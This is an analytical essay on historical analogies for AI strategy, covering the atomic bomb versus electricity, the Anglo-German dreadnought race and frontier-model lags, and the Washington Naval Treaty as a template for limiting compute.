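# Historical analogies for advanced AI between the atomic bomb and electricity

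## What a historical analogy claims, and how the atomic bomb differs from electricity

A historical analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) is an inference that, because AI resembles a past case in some ways, it will also resemble that case in another way that matters for policy. The policy that someone draws from the analogy is its prescription. Strategists rely most on analogies to the atomic bomb and electricity. The atomic bomb represents a weapon that decides wars and gives its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. Electricity represents a general-purpose technology, one that the whole economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions.

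A government that expects AI to be like the atomic bomb will race to build it, guard it and try to keep others from getting it, while one that expects AI to be like electricity will worry about whether its factories, hospitals and ministries can use it well. Many other technologies, including battleships, aircraft, radar, oil and early computers, fall between the two, and some may fit AI better than either.

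### The form of the inference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reduces the argument to three steps:

1. The source (the familiar case) is like the target (the new one) in certain known ways.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target probably has that feature too, or one like it.

John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on his work in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the features that both cases share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet tested in the target, including the one the argument sets out to infer. The same encyclopedia's *Models in Science* illustrates this by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Both have mass, but only the balls have colours.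 Whether they scatter alike when they collide is the kind of open question that leads to experiments.

A common proposal in AI governance is to limit AI by having international inspectors keep account of advanced chips, as they do of uranium. The positive analogy is that both a bomb and a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) need a scarce physical input that few suppliers make. The negative analogy includes two differences that Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports from the literature on chips: chips emit no radiation that would reveal them, and a developer can release a finished model in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel. The neutral analogy includes the question of whether rival states would let inspectors into their data centres. The inferred feature is that whoever accounts for the input controls the output. This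 inference is weak because counting chips might reveal that someone is training a large model, but it doesn't control a model that has already got out.

The number of similarities matters much less than whether they are causally relevant to the conclusion. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they, like Earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities were real, but hardly any of them did much to support his conclusion. Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected to the inferred one in the source, and that the known differences not break that connection. The encyclopedia describes this as a little too strict and cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties common to lightning and laboratory electricity and guessed, with no causal explanation, that metal points would attract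 lightning too. Franklin could call for a test ("Let the experiment be made"), and his guess proved right. Strategists can't run such a test, and they have only one case each of the atomic bomb's invention and the outbreak of war in 1914. A causal explanation is almost their only basis for treating a similarity as more than coincidence, so Hesse's conditions are worth keeping here.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements look alike. A data centre looks nothing like a dockyard, but the rivals building them may stand in the same relation, each fearing what the other is building. Even a sound analogy may show only that a conclusion deserves investigation, not that it is probable.

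### How analogies mislead policymakers

In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned their way into the Vietnam War and identified six ways an analogy helps a decision-maker. It helps them define the situation, judge the stakes and find a course of action. It also helps them assess how likely that course is to succeed, whether it is morally right, and what could go wrong.

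American officials who compared Vietnam to Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, favoured intervening. So did those who compared it to Korea, where American troops had beaten back an invasion from the north. But Korea also made them cautious, because the advance towards the Chinese border had brought China into that war. Others compared Vietnam to Dien Bien Phu, where the French were defeated in 1954, and expected America to lose too.

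The problem is that people accept all six together. Someone who accepts the phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI" has accepted, without argument, that there is a race, that national survival depends on it, that a crash programme is the answer and that crash programmes work. Analogies also tend to oversimplify. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* objects that historical lessons keep a single cause and drop the context; the lesson of Munich, for example, offers only appeasement or resistance.

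Irrelevant details can trigger a historical comparison, as the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed in an experiment published in 1981. He gave students a description of an invented crisis, in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. The relevant facts were the same for everyone, but incidental details differed. Some students read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars, that the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall and that the president came from New York, as Franklin Roosevelt had. Others read of small boats, of Dean Rusk Hall (Rusk was secretary of state during the Vietnam War) and of a president from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson. Students who got the Second World War details recommended a more forceful response. Yet the two groups did not differ in how closely they thought the crisis resembled either war, so the details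 seem to have influenced the students without their noticing. The students had nothing at stake, and officials have staffs to correct them, though Khong's archival work suggests that the staffs don't always help.

A single word can have a milder effect of the same kind. In a 2011 study described by Maas (2023) in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style policies. Most people in both groups favoured law and order, so the word shifted opinion without reversing it. The study doesn't show whether "bomb" and "electricity" shift opinion on AI by as much. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analyses the metaphors that the public chooses for AI, which is evidence of what people already think. Testing whether the comparisons influence opinion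 would require assigning them to people at random and then asking which policies they recommend.

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, proposed a procedure for staff in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The staff first write down what they know about the present, what is unclear and what they presume. Only then do they list the similarities and differences between the present and the past. The aim, as War on the Rocks recounts, was to slow the "plunge toward action". Neustadt and May discussed the swine flu scare of 1976, when health officials saw a strain that they linked to the pandemic of 1918. The US government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. A list would have included some differences that weakened the comparison, such as the strain's death toll of one soldier at one army camp.

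### Between the bomb and electricity

People in Washington more readily compare advanced AI to the atomic bomb than to electricity. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) cites a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, many people have in mind artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought. By contrast, the political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI is much closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon (quoted in Ding and Dafoe 2021, *The Logic of Strategic Assets*).

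The bomb and electricity differ along at least five dimensions, and a historical case can resemble the bomb on one and electricity on another.

| Dimension | Atomic bomb | Electricity | A case in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| How decisive it is | One aircraft could destroy a city | No state won a war simply by electrifying first | The battleship *Dreadnought* outclassed every other ship in 1906, for a few years |
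| How fast it spreads | Nine states in eighty years | Most of the world in about a century | Computers took decades to get from laboratories to ordinary offices |
| Whether anyone can count it | Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium | Nobody would try to count the motors | Battleships: few, large and hard to hide |
| Who builds it | Governments | Private firms and local utilities | Aircraft makers: private, but hungry for military orders |
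| How far civil and military uses separate | A warhead has no ordinary civil use | The same current runs a barracks and a bakery | A chemical works can turn out fertiliser or explosives |

AI resembles the bomb in some ways and electricity in others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a whole private sector builds it, which puts it near electricity. Its spread is harder to classify, because training a frontier model takes enormous resources, but very little can stop the use of an open-weight model once a developer publishes it. Anyone with the hardware can run such a model's trained parameters, and a cheap round of further training removes its safeguards. AI is closer to the bomb in how easily it can be counted, because both depend on finite physical inputs, though this applies to chips and not to models. Its civil and military uses can hardly be separated, since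 the same model can summarise a contract or an intelligence report.

Most of the policy dispute depends on the remaining difference, decisiveness. There is also the least evidence about it, because the claim usually concerns AI systems more capable than any that exist.

### What makes a technology strategic

Both camps call AI "strategic", often without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe give the word a definition. A strategic asset is an important asset that brings wider costs or benefits which firms and armed services will not take into account unaided, and which fall on one nation more than on its rivals. They put this as a product:

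**Strategic level = Importance × Externality × Nationalization**

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, so a firm or a navy acting in its own interest will invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalization here means how far those effects fall on one nation and not on its rivals, not state ownership.

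Because the three factors are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the product zero. Ding and Dafoe simplify their examples to ones and zeros. Wheat is important, but plenty of countries sell it, so it gets 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. Publications in basic science benefit people far beyond those who paid for them, but rivals can read them too, so they get 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Aircraft engines score 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Machine guns are essential to an infantry platoon, but they fail the test because almost any country can make or buy them. The formula ranks technologies by how badly they would fare without a government's help, not by how frightening they are, so even nuclear weapons may score low if governments already give them all the attention they warrant.

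Externalities arise through what Ding and Dafoe call three logics:

- **Cumulative.** Experience and scale raise barriers that newcomers struggle to climb. Despite state support, Chinese makers of aircraft engines were still behind the leaders when Ding and Dafoe wrote, because research is expensive and the learning curve is steep.
- **Infrastructure.** Benefits spill across the economy and the investor cannot collect them. American railways between 1850 and 1890 moved workers, let factories grow and carried fresh food to distant cities, and no railway company could charge for all of that.
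- **Dependency.** Few sellers supply the asset and nothing else will do, so an enemy can cut it off, as the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War.

Oil shows all three at once. So does AI, in Ding and Dafoe's view, but they ranked infrastructure first and thought that dependency, mostly on chips, was getting disproportionate attention. A weakness of their ranking is that it relies on the expectation that AI's diffusion, its spread through the economy, will take decades and require complementary inventions, much as electric power in factories required the steam turbine. That expectation is itself a historical analogy, with slow diffusion as the inferred feature. If AI can do some of the inventing and adapting, diffusion may be faster.

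Ding and Dafoe support their theory with the example of American alarm over Japan in the 1980s. In 1986 Washington treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and got Japan and other countries to limit their exports. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who had been making America less dependent on Japan. Meanwhile, defence planners paid little attention to rayon fibre until 1988, when Avtex, the only producer of a kind that American missiles and rockets needed, announced that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe say the episode illustrates the theory but cannot prove it, which is fair, since this sort of mistake is easy to find in hindsight. The formula also has no units, and it works best as a checklist that makes people say which of the three factors they mean.

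### A crowded field

Maas lists 55 analogies for AI under five themes: what it is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, and what side effects it has. Most are not historical, such as AI as a brain, a black box, an alien, or a slave. Nuclear weapons and electricity both appear under the uses of AI. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for "stochastic parrot", a nickname for models that string words together by probability. But a historical analogy can be wrong when it is used to infer a specific feature of AI, because AI may turn out not to have that feature. The literature keeps growing, and by November 2025 the blog Making Science Public (2025) had counted dozens of papers on AI metaphors.

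The nuclear comparison alone fills a review. Hatz found 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and sorted them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and safety regulation at home. Their critics say that AI is software, that private firms build it and that it has had no Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison has uses that don't depend on close similarity:

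- It lends a vocabulary. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it.
- It supplies warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way to lock in the American lead.
- It makes radical proposals respectable, since serious people once made them about the bomb.

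The points about vocabulary and radical proposals stand, but warnings do require the causal similarity that Hatz hoped to do without. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a lesson for AI only if whatever caused it is also present in AI. Her sample also favors her conclusion, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and an author who sees no lessons in the nuclear record is unlikely to have made any.

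Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks the nuclear analogy has "won out" over its competitors and is misdirecting policy. She names three parts of it that analysts have neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She finds the comparison of command partly useful, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can make a similarly solitary decision to release a model. People worry about one person's unchecked authority in both cases, even though missiles kill within the hour and a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude from the same history that governing AI at home is more urgent than creating international frameworks, and harder.

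The economic historian Adam Tooze has a more sweeping complaint. People begin with uncertainty, reach for history and come back with a story that ends well, Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization*; the nuclear arms race is a comfort because everyone knows that the world survived it. The charge sticks to cases that people choose for their endings. It has less force against the railways of 1914, whose timetables helped carry Europe into a catastrophe, or against any comparison that has to answer the same four questions however it ended:

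1. What actually happened?
2. Which feature of the case is AI supposed to share?
3. What policy follows if AI does share it?
4. Does AI have that feature, along with whatever produced it the first time?

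## HMS Dreadnought and whether a new generation erases the leader's advantage

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior to its predecessors that navies began to classify battleships by whether they came before or after it. Britain had the world's largest fleet, and nearly all of it now fell into the older class. Leaders in AI similarly worry that a lead in one generation may count for little in the next, because a new frontier model can be far better than last year's.

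### What changed in 1906

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones. Gunners found the range by watching where their shells splashed, which was hard when guns of several sizes were firing at once. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, backed the design for *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns and no intermediate ones. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side where older ships could fire four, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. Steam turbines replaced piston engines, which tended to break down after long runs at full speed. Older battleships made 15 to 18 knots and *Dreadnought* could hold almost 21, so its captain could usually decide whether to fight.

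*Jane's Fighting Ships*, the standard annual on the world's navies, rated *Dreadnought* equal to two or three ordinary battleships. The speed of its construction alarmed rivals as much as the ship itself. Portsmouth dockyard laid the keel in October 1905 and the ship was in service 14 months later, partly because the builders used guns and turrets already made for other vessels. The US Navy laid down its first two comparable ships in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910.

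### The race with Germany

Germany had been expanding its fleet since 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz. *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* (Bellin, 2023) explains his "risk theory" that a big enough German fleet would make war too dangerous for Britain, which would then have to bargain. Tirpitz did not expect to beat the Royal Navy. In 1905, he decided to match the new British type of battleship.

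Naval power at this time meant capital ships: battleships, and the faster but more thinly armoured battlecruisers. Counting those of the new kind by the date they entered service, the two fleets grew like this:

| End of year | Britain | Germany | British margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1908 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1909 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
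| 1912 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| 1913 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 | 12 |

Totals vary by a ship or two, depending on how historians treat vessels still on trials.

Britain's lead stayed at five ships for three years, and British politicians expected it to shrink. A German law of 1908 had raised the building rate to four big ships a year. That autumn the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had started an extra battleship early. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. In 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, warned that Britain's lead could be down to 16 ships to 13 by 1911 and that Germany would probably have 21 big ships by the spring of 1912. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted the money for welfare reforms, resisted. The Conservatives answered with the slogan "We want eight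 and we won't wait". The government first agreed to four ships, with four more if necessary, and then built all eight.

McKenna's forecast was far too high. Germany had nine dreadnoughts at the end of 1911 and 13 a year later, as Tirpitz had told the Reichstag to expect. But most of the eight that joined the British fleet in 1912 came from the 1909 decision, so the false alarm gave Britain a lasting lead.

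In 1912 Germany stopped trying to close the gap and put its army first, because Russia was enlarging its own. The German chancellor offered to accept British naval superiority in return for a promise of neutrality. Britain declined because it already had that superiority. Early in 1913 Tirpitz said publicly that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German.

### The argument from the reset

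An argument for AI that starts from *Dreadnought* has three steps:

1. A new type makes the existing stock nearly worthless.
2. The leader owns most of that stock, so its accumulated lead vanishes and everyone starts level.
3. The leader should therefore delay the new type or, if it can't, build it first and fastest.

No prominent author seems to have examined at length whether a new generation of AI would erase the leader's advantage, though people often make that charge about HMS Dreadnought. Fisher's critics, in his own day and since, have accused him of throwing away Britain's advantage in older battleships and inviting Germany to start a new race on equal terms.

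The first step overstates the loss. If *Jane's* was right, an old battleship was still worth a third or a half of a new one. Suppose a leader has 40 old ships and its rival has 20. If an old ship is worth a third of a new one, the leader's 20 extra ships are worth about seven new ones, so to draw level the rival must build seven new ships before the leader builds any. Navies also kept using their old ships. Britain sent them to the Dardanelles in 1915, and Germany took six to the Battle of Jutland in 1916. The critics could have stressed more that the loss kept recurring. Within five years newer battleships outclassed *Dreadnought* itself, so a leader had to keep spending to maintain its position.

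The second step is mistaken because, although Britain lost some of the value of its old fleet, it kept the shipyards, gun factories, trained crews and tax revenue it needed to build a new one. Germany's first ship of the new type entered service 34 months after Britain's. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal for the larger hulls, and finished only in the summer of 1914. Its national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908, the Reichstag disliked new taxes, and the country was also paying for the largest army in Europe after Russia's.

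Still, the critics are partly right. Britain had three and a half times as many of the new ships as Germany at the end of 1909, but only about one and a half times as many two years later. If everyone had kept building the old type, Britain's huge existing fleet would have kept the ratio higher for longer. The switch to a new type gave Tirpitz a chance to catch up, but he lacked the money to do so.

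A British delay would have held back only Britain, because other navies were already pursuing all-big-gun ships. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had publicised the idea in 1903, and the Admiralty knew of American, Italian and Japanese plans. Japan laid down such a ship five months before *Dreadnought*, but a shortage of heavy guns forced it to finish the ship with a mixture of calibres.

But Britain had a third option besides delaying and building first. For much of the nineteenth century, the Admiralty had let France try out new types of ship and then outbuilt it. After the French launched the armoured *Gloire* in 1859, Britain launched the larger and better *Warrior* the next year. A leader with faster shipyards can let a rival go first, but the danger is that the rival has the better ship until the leader catches up. In 1906 that interval might have been short, given how slowly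 the Americans built their equivalent of *Dreadnought*.

Some historians doubt that Fisher cared about the battleship lead at all. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert argue that he wanted to save money as much as to outclass Germany. On their account, he preferred battlecruisers, which could hunt down raiders across the oceans, and flotillas of submarines and torpedo craft, which could make the waters around Britain too dangerous for an invader. *Dreadnought* was a compromise with colleagues who wanted a battleship. Other historians think this account makes Fisher's shifting opinions look too much like a plan. The vessels he preferred had mixed results in the war. Three British battlecruisers blew up at Jutland, but submarines, as Bellin notes, had more effect on the war than battleships did, although Germany had built too few of them to win it. A navy can therefore lead in the type of ship used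 to compare fleets and still be vulnerable to a type that gets less attention.

### Who could follow

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz, who likened AI to electricity, proposes adoption-capacity theory, in which the spread of a military innovation depends on the financial intensity and organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is the innovation's cost per unit, allowing for whether commercial industry shares the development cost. Organisational capital is an armed service's ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. If an innovation needs a lot of money but little reorganisation, rich established powers keep their lead. If it needs deep reorganisation, they may be slower than newcomers with fewer habits to break. States that can't adopt it can look for allies, find a counter or stay out of the contest.

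For a navy that already ran battleships, the obstacle to acquiring dreadnoughts was mainly money. The early followers were Germany, the United States and Japan, all industrial powers. Brazil could buy dreadnoughts but had trouble operating them. It ordered two from British yards and received the first in 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had one. That November the crews mutinied against flogging, and Brazil struggled afterwards to keep the ships in fighting condition.

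Horowitz's two requirements have different implications for who can build frontier models. Training one is extremely expensive, which favours those who are already rich. But the technology is commercial, so customers and investors help pay for training, and more competitors can attempt it than could have built a battleship. Gul (2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*.

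### Data centres as shipyards

AI models do lose their lead quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. In spring 2026, it gave 999 points to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 11 weeks later (CAISI, 2026). The newer model had about four times the odds of success.

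Whether a new generation erases a lead depends on what the lead consists of. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes the lead in AI mainly to compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, so it is more like a shipyard than a ship, and it carries over to the next generation. Staff carry over too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

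Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the compute might keep up:

- It can invent better methods, but the leaders have talent as well and can test more ideas.
- It can copy published or leaked methods, but the leaders copy in return, and a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own.
- It can train on text that the leader's model has generated, a practice loosely called distillation. This may cut the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold.

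Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has no naval equivalent. German engineers could not build their own battleships more cheaply by watching a British one at gunnery practice. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. Distillation helps explain why a tenfold difference in compute has produced a lead of months rather than years.

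Several bodies have measured that lead. Epoch AI tracks it with an index that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for models. After evaluating DeepSeek, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from the company formerly called Zhipu AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on the lead in hacking.

| Tester | Models behind the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
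| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

These lags are much shorter than Germany's 34 months, but a training run takes a few months, while Germany's first dreadnought took over two years to build. Relative to build time, the AI leaders may be at least as far ahead as Fisher was.

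Reports from later in 2026 disagreed about whether Chinese models had caught up with American ones. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). It had beaten the top American models in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. But British and American government testers found that it performed well below the newest frontier models at hacking, as reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, a record low. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing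 export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek picked. CAISI estimated eight months using a set of tests it had fixed in advance, some of them unpublished. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%; on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Easy tests hide a gap because weaker models also do well on them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can measure the gap across generations. The estimates of six to eight months for leading Chinese models deserve more trust than "all but erased", but they describe particular models on particular tasks.

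### What a leader should take from it

The naval race suggests that protecting the capacity to build matters more than protecting any one product. Churchill, who ran the navy from 1911, wanted Germany to see that for all its efforts it would "only be more hopelessly behind". The equivalent today would be to keep adding chips, electricity and skilled staff faster than anyone else. A leader that does so has little reason to fear a new generation. Holding a generation back alone is a poor strategy when rivals are close, as they were in 1905 and are now. Joint restraint is a different proposal, and the naval powers agreed to it only after the First World War, when they limited capital ships by treaty.

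Racing to build first is dangerous in AI in a way it wasn't in 1906, when a hastily built battleship might waste money or sink. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discusses a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. If each side fears the other getting there first more than it fears the system itself, each has a reason to launch one that is unfinished and unsafe. Winning the battleship race also didn't keep Britain out of war with Germany in 1914. Phillip Karber's foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023) presents this as one of the race's most powerful lessons.

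The comparison between battleships and AI models is most misleading about how easily they can be counted and how they are used. Anyone could count the battleships in a harbour, and a hull took years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch. Even so, during the naval scare of 1909, the British government overestimated Germany's 1912 fleet by more than half. Governments have much less evidence about a rival's unreleased models, so a similar scare would be easier to start and harder to disprove.

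A battleship also had a single purpose, to fight other ships, so it lost value as soon as a better one could beat it. Last year's AI model can still draft the same contracts and find the same bugs. For most customers, price may matter more than having the most advanced model, and CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The first step of the reset argument is therefore weak for ordinary commerce, but stronger where models work directly against each other, as when one attacks a computer network and another defends it.

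AI models, unlike *Dreadnought*, can also help build their successors. AI companies already use their models in research, and Epoch AI expects the benefit to grow over the next few years. The companies with the most compute can run the most copies of their best model, so their lead could widen with each generation even if each company's share of the chips stayed the same.

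## The Washington Naval Treaty and capping computing power by ratio

The naval race that started with *Dreadnought* ended in war, and soon after the armistice the winners began a new race. The United States had sixteen capital ships on order, and Japan wanted a fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. Britain, which was heavily in debt to America, ordered four huge battlecruisers in 1921 to keep up. In February 1922 all three, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington that stopped most of this building. Great powers have rarely capped their main weapon by fixed national shares, so the treaty is an obvious model for anyone who wants the United States and China to limit compute.

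### The terms

The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gave each navy one total for capital ships and another for aircraft carriers:

| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
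| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The treaty limited capital ships to a displacement of 35,000 tons and guns of 16-inch calibre. It also named the capital ships each navy could keep: 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 for Japan. Those three had to dispose of all their others, finished or unfinished, by breaking them up, sinking them or using them as targets, one ship at a time. They had to remove the guns and ammunition from these ships within six months. With some exceptions, no signatory could lay down a new capital ship until November 1931.

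Several of the exceptions came from a bargain over one ship, the *Mutsu*, which Japan was determined to keep. Japan scrapped more of its older ships instead, the United States finished two battleships that were over 90 percent complete, and Britain got permission to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018).

The treaty relied on paperwork to check compliance. Governments had to tell one another when they authorised, laid down and finished a replacement ship, and how big it was, but nobody had the right to inspect a ship or a dockyard. The drafters did define the unit of measurement carefully. They fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds and defined a ship's displacement as its weight ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel avoided penalising navies that had to carry it across oceans.

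The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. The promise covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong but not Hawaii. For Britain, it applied only east of longitude 110°E, which excluded Singapore.

### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

Japan's navy had wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of America's because its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack, whereas at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times the size, which was enough.

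The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the delegation and worried more about what America would build without a treaty. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that a treaty limiting Japan would also make the Americans shrink their fleet, which would reduce the threat to Japan. *Washington Naval Treaty* reports that Japan came to the talks with 55 percent of America's capital ships and 18 percent of its gross domestic product. The 60 percent on offer was more than Japan had, and far more than it could have kept in an arms race. Its navy was already taking about a third of the state's budget. The ban on fortifications made up part of the difference, because it left the American fleet without a strong base closer than Hawaii.

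The Americans also knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office in New York was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. In a telegram of 28 November 1921, which Yardley printed in his memoir *The American Black Chamber* (1931), Tokyo told the delegates to try for 65 percent if they couldn't get 70, and to accept 60 if they had to, provided that Pacific defences stayed as they were. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, held out for 60 and got it. He might have got it anyway, since his opening offer was close to the existing balance of the fleets, but the intelligence meant he could wait without much fear that Japan would walk out.

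### What the limits did

After Britain laid down its two permitted battleships at the end of 1922, none of the three largest navies started another until 1937. The US Navy's spending fell from about $650 million in fiscal year 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, though some of the drop came from demobilisation after the war.

The rivalry then shifted to cruisers, because the treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. All five navies began building cruisers up to those limits. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals. The London treaty of 1930 set them, allowing Japan about 60 percent of the American total in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and an equal total in submarines. It also extended the battleship holiday through 1936, according to the first article in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation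 and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Many Japanese officers thought the ratio was insulting as well as dangerous. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the treaty expired on 31 December 1936.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, draws a warning for AI from how the treaty ended. Its *AI Dialogue with China* grants that the treaty appeared to work for about a decade. But it argues that the treaty favoured whoever was willing to abandon it, because when Japan left and began building without limits, the others had organised their navies around rules Japan no longer recognised.

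That account is partly wrong about how the treaty ended. Under its terms, one party's notice ended the treaty for everyone on the same day two years later, which gave all of them time to plan. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and Japan started the giant *Yamato* ten months later.

R Street could have used better evidence. Japan's *Myōkō* class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by roughly a tenth, and Italy's cruisers exceeded it too. Outsiders could count the ships but could not weigh them. In March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty, without Japan, that limited battleship guns to 14 inches unless Japan refused to join. Britain's new battleships got 14-inch guns, while Japan's *Yamato* got 18-inch ones. Restraint did put Britain at a disadvantage, but this came from a new decision to keep limits after Japan had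 left.

Much of America's weakness was its own choice, because Congress did not vote to build up to the treaty limits until 1934. Once Japan was free to build, so was the United States. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the fleet by 70 percent, the sort of race Katō had gone to Washington to avoid. The treaty seems to have prevented a battleship race for more than a decade, though it lasted only as long as Japan's government wanted it to. It is much harder to show that the treaty gave Japan a lasting advantage.

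### A ceiling for everyone, or a ratio between states

The closest thing to a naval treaty for AI is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

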